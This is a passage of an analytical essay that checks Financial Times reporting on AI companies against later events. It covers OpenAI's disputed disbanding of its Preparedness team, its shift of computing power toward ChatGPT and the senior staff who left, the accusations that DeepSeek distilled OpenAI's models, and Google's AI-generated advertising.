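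OpenAI then denied the FT story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The company sent the same statement to the technology site Engadget, which had summarised the story. Engadget apologised for "the inaccurate information" and wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that, as it understood matters, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

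The two sides agree on a good deal of the FT's account, and those parts hold up. Separate senior people are responsible for the main risks, which TNW noted was not in dispute. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

The disagreement is about whether the remaining group is still a team. "Disbanded" would be wrong if it meant that OpenAI had stopped assessing catastrophic risks, but the FT did not report that. The word could be fair if it means that the group no longer has its own head and its members now work in separate teams, even though OpenAI still uses the name. In its statement, OpenAI lists three leaders and the person above them, but does not name a new head of Preparedness or say whether the former members still work together.

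An earlier episode slightly favours OpenAI. In April 2025, after a previous head of Preparedness had stepped down, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI later recruited Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, so sharing the work did not end the team that time. The episode could also mean that the team had been a loose grouping for a while, which would make it hard to say exactly when it ceased to exist.

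Engadget's apology adds little support to OpenAI's denial, because Engadget had no sources of its own for the original claim and did not explain why it believed Scandinaro's move was the only change. TNW also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. On 18 August, TNW noted that the FT had not withdrawn its report. This suggests the FT still trusted its sources then, but a newspaper can stand by a mistaken story, just as ByteDance stood by a mistaken denial. Whether OpenAI disbanded the team is disputed, and organisation charts from before and after July, or an on-the-record account by a former member, would probably settle it.

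Even if the work continues, the structure matters because a single team can compare risks across subjects and gives outsiders somebody to hold responsible for a bad decision. TNW also made the case for splitting the team up, because specialists who sit with the engineers may understand the models better and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and ignored.

OpenAI's later publications show that it continued to assess its models. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the new versions did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its framework, according to Fortune (2026). These ratings do not show whether the people who did the assessments belonged to a Preparedness team.

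## Reports on competition checked against later events

In February 2026, six months before the dispute over the Preparedness team, the FT reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper cited ten current and former employees and linked the change to the departure of three senior people. The Irish Times' reprint, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, names no author, so the story is included here only as context.

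OpenAI was under pressure from two rivals. Google's new model, Gemini 3, had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude had become much better at writing code, and Anthropic was gaining business customers. In December 2025 Altman responded with a "code red" memo directing staff to improve ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI still had to convince investors that it would earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

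Researchers at OpenAI must ask top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. Several people close to the company told the FT that executives had spent months refusing requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granting them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models, though the FT attributed this claim to only one person.

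### Chen's denial

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the FT that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment", and that hundreds of projects were exploring questions beyond any single product.

Chen and the FT's sources could all be right, because "long-term research" and "research outside language models" are different categories. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI spent 60 per cent of its computing power on long-term research, and that 95 per cent of that went to language models. Chen's statement would be true, but long-term research on everything else would get only 3 per cent of the company's computing power. There could still be hundreds of projects, because each could be very small. The FT's sources were also describing a change, and long-term research's share could have fallen a long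 way while remaining a majority.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have expected better language models to both advance foundational research and improve ChatGPT. Chen described the company's long-term goal as an "automated researcher". According to people familiar with his views, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considered the existing language-model design more promising than the alternative one colleague wanted to pursue. A researcher working on something else would see only that the computing power had gone to other work.

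The claim that OpenAI moved resources away from experimental research is therefore disputed. Chen's published reply did not address the refused requests, and checking whether they were refused would require OpenAI's internal records of who asked for computing power and who got it. The refusals are plausible, because established AI companies often complained of lacking the data-centre capacity for speculative research, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. But with that shortage, some researchers would probably have gone without even if Altman had never declared a code red.

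OpenAI has since closed Sora. This fits the report that executives cared less about video, and anyone who read the story in February would have been less surprised by the closure. But companies also close well-funded products that cost too much to run or attract too few users, so the closure does not show that the Sora team was short of resources in 2025. OpenAI's later successes with language models don't settle the argument either, because Chen could cite them as proof that long-term research was thriving, while the FT's sources could cite them as proof that the money went to language models.

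### Why three senior people left

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning models, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. In a memo he shared on X, he wrote that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", as quoted by TechBriefly (2026). He was interested in continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek told the FT that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his appeals for more staff and computing power, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki.

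Tworek's words support the FT's explanation, although the public part of his memo does not mention ChatGPT or computing power. But the same story also cites people familiar with the dispute who said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach. If so, Tworek may have lost an argument about which research would work, and the push to improve ChatGPT may have had little to do with it.

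The other two departures fit the FT's account less well. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, three months before the code red. His farewell message, which TechBriefly also quotes, described a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting OpenAI. That is a complaint about independence, which could arise even if OpenAI took no computing power away from research.

Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of people becoming attached to the chatbot. Vallone did not comment. Her work was about ChatGPT, so her departure is poor evidence that OpenAI deprived its other work of resources.

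The claim that the change in strategy caused the three exits is partly confirmed. All three people left, and Tworek's public explanation matches the claim. But Cunningham gave another reason, and only anonymous sources have explained Vallone's exit.

### Better models or more users

A former employee told the FT that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models", which left OpenAI less able to slow down. The Gemini 3 benchmark results support this for Google. The story's case for Anthropic is narrower because it rests on progress in coding. The claim is partly confirmed for early 2026. Rankings from late 2026 can't add much because they would involve different models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

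Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, thought OpenAI's advantage had moved from research to the habits of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, which rivals would find harder to overcome. She thought that asking who had the best model was the wrong question.

The user numbers show that ChatGPT was popular, but Xiao's argument requires people to stay when a competitor offers something better. Altman does not seem to have relied on that, since he declared an emergency when Google's model pulled ahead. A large audience is also hard to turn into revenue. OpenAI could sell advertising from early 2026, but Instant Checkout failed. Confirming Xiao's forecast would take a long period in which OpenAI had the weaker model and still kept its users.

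### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

In an earlier story about competition, published in January 2025, Criddle and Eleanor Olcott reported that OpenAI had found evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, used OpenAI's models to train its own. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and US share prices had plunged. DeepSeek was accused of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. OSnews quotes the story's opening under both reporters' names, which confirms Criddle's byline. It found the complaint ironic because OpenAI claims the right to train on other people's work without asking.

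OpenAI made very little public at the time. It told the FT that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*. In a more cautious public statement, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said it was still reviewing the signs. Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had offered no proof. Bloomberg gave the most specific detail, reporting that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leaving in late 2024 through OpenAI developer accounts that Microsoft believed were connected to DeepSeek.

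OpenAI had an obvious reason to talk to the FT, because if R1 owed its quality to OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's low costs would be less impressive and less alarming to OpenAI's investors. Unlike the story on safety testing, this one suited OpenAI, and it appeared nine months after the FT signed its licensing deal with the company. But Criddle and Olcott attributed the accusation to OpenAI, and the company's own statements confirm that attribution.

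DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the training data for the base model on which they built R1 had probably included some AI-generated text from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained this base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

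The passage containing this denial says that R1 also used non-reasoning examples from the fine-tuning data of another DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek's statements about reasoning examples and the base model do not cover that data. DeepSeek could therefore have told the referees the truth and still have trained R1 partly on answers it deliberately collected from OpenAI.

OpenAI made its accusation more specific in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee on China. It wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said the methods were new and that DeepSeek was using them to train R1's successor. The memo is therefore better evidence of DeepSeek's later conduct than of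 how it made R1.

The US government sided with OpenAI in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, using models that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data acquired through distillation.

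The agencies' starting date matches Microsoft's reported discovery, but this may not be independent evidence, because the agencies may have relied on what OpenAI and Microsoft told them. Their section on DeepSeek states findings without the supporting account records or traffic logs. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or have merged several campaigns into one list. Either way, the list does not show which data went into the original R1.

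Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Scientists who describe such work in published papers evidently do not regard it as theft, and it is not illegal. These examples make it more believable that DeepSeek did the same, but they are about other organisations.

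OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs is still disputed, though the evidence now favours it. Settling the dispute would require the account logs from late 2024 or DeepSeek's fine-tuning data.

### How much distillation helped

The agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official and the two people speak for opposite sides of a trade dispute, so the technical evidence deserves more weight than either account.

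DeepSeek built R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and receives a reward when its answer is correct. This method does not require another model's worked solutions. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not be certain that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried to reproduce the method, and their results suggested to him that it worked well enough without such examples. This shows that DeepSeek could have built R1 without distillation, but does not establish whether it did.

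In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, explains that developers mostly use distilled answers in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates examples. He says the answers can be very useful when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics. A long stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As developers have expanded this later stage, distillation has contributed less to the final result. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

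The Chinese companies' use of distillation also varied in scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert called DeepSeek's share negligible for a model of that size, but thought MiniMax's was enough to make a real difference. Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, so its figures don't measure how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI. Lambert also thinks that distillation mattered more before reinforcement learning grew so large. R1, the model in Criddle and Olcott's story, dates from the beginning of that growth, so his scepticism about the models of 2026 applies less strongly to it.

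### Google's plan for AI-written advertising

In April 2023, the FT reported that Google would bring generative AI into its advertising business within months. The reporters had seen an internal presentation to advertisers titled "AI-powered ads 2023". The available copy, Today in the Markets' *Google to deploy generative AI to create sophisticated ad campaigns*, has no byline, so this story is also included only as context.

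According to the presentation, advertisers would supply pictures, video and text, and the AI would "remix" them into advertisements for a chosen audience and sales target. Google would build this into Performance Max, which already decides where a client's advertisements run and how to spend the budget. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google will offer ad clients A.I.-generated marketing campaigns* that a Google spokesman, asked about the story, said only that the company was continuing to explore how AI could improve advertisers' material.

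The following month, at its annual marketing event, Google announced that it was bringing generative AI to Performance Max. An advertiser would provide a website address, and the AI would learn about the brand, write the text and suggest new images. The announcement confirms the main claim, including the product and the timing of the plan. It only partly confirms the "remix", because it described how the AI would produce text and images but not how it would rework a client's video.

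Google's spokesman had told Mollman that invented facts would not be a problem because the AI worked from the advertiser's existing material. The design also weakened that assurance, since a system that writes new text and creates new pictures has more room for error than he suggested. One person familiar with the presentation had warned the FT that the tool had "no idea what the truth is".

The story was accurate, but a wider launch was easy to predict. Google had already let some advertisers test AI-written copy for search ads a few weeks earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is This Google's Generative AI In Google Ads Test Showed Internally* (2023). The mention of Performance Max was harder to predict, and the FT could report it because it had seen the document.
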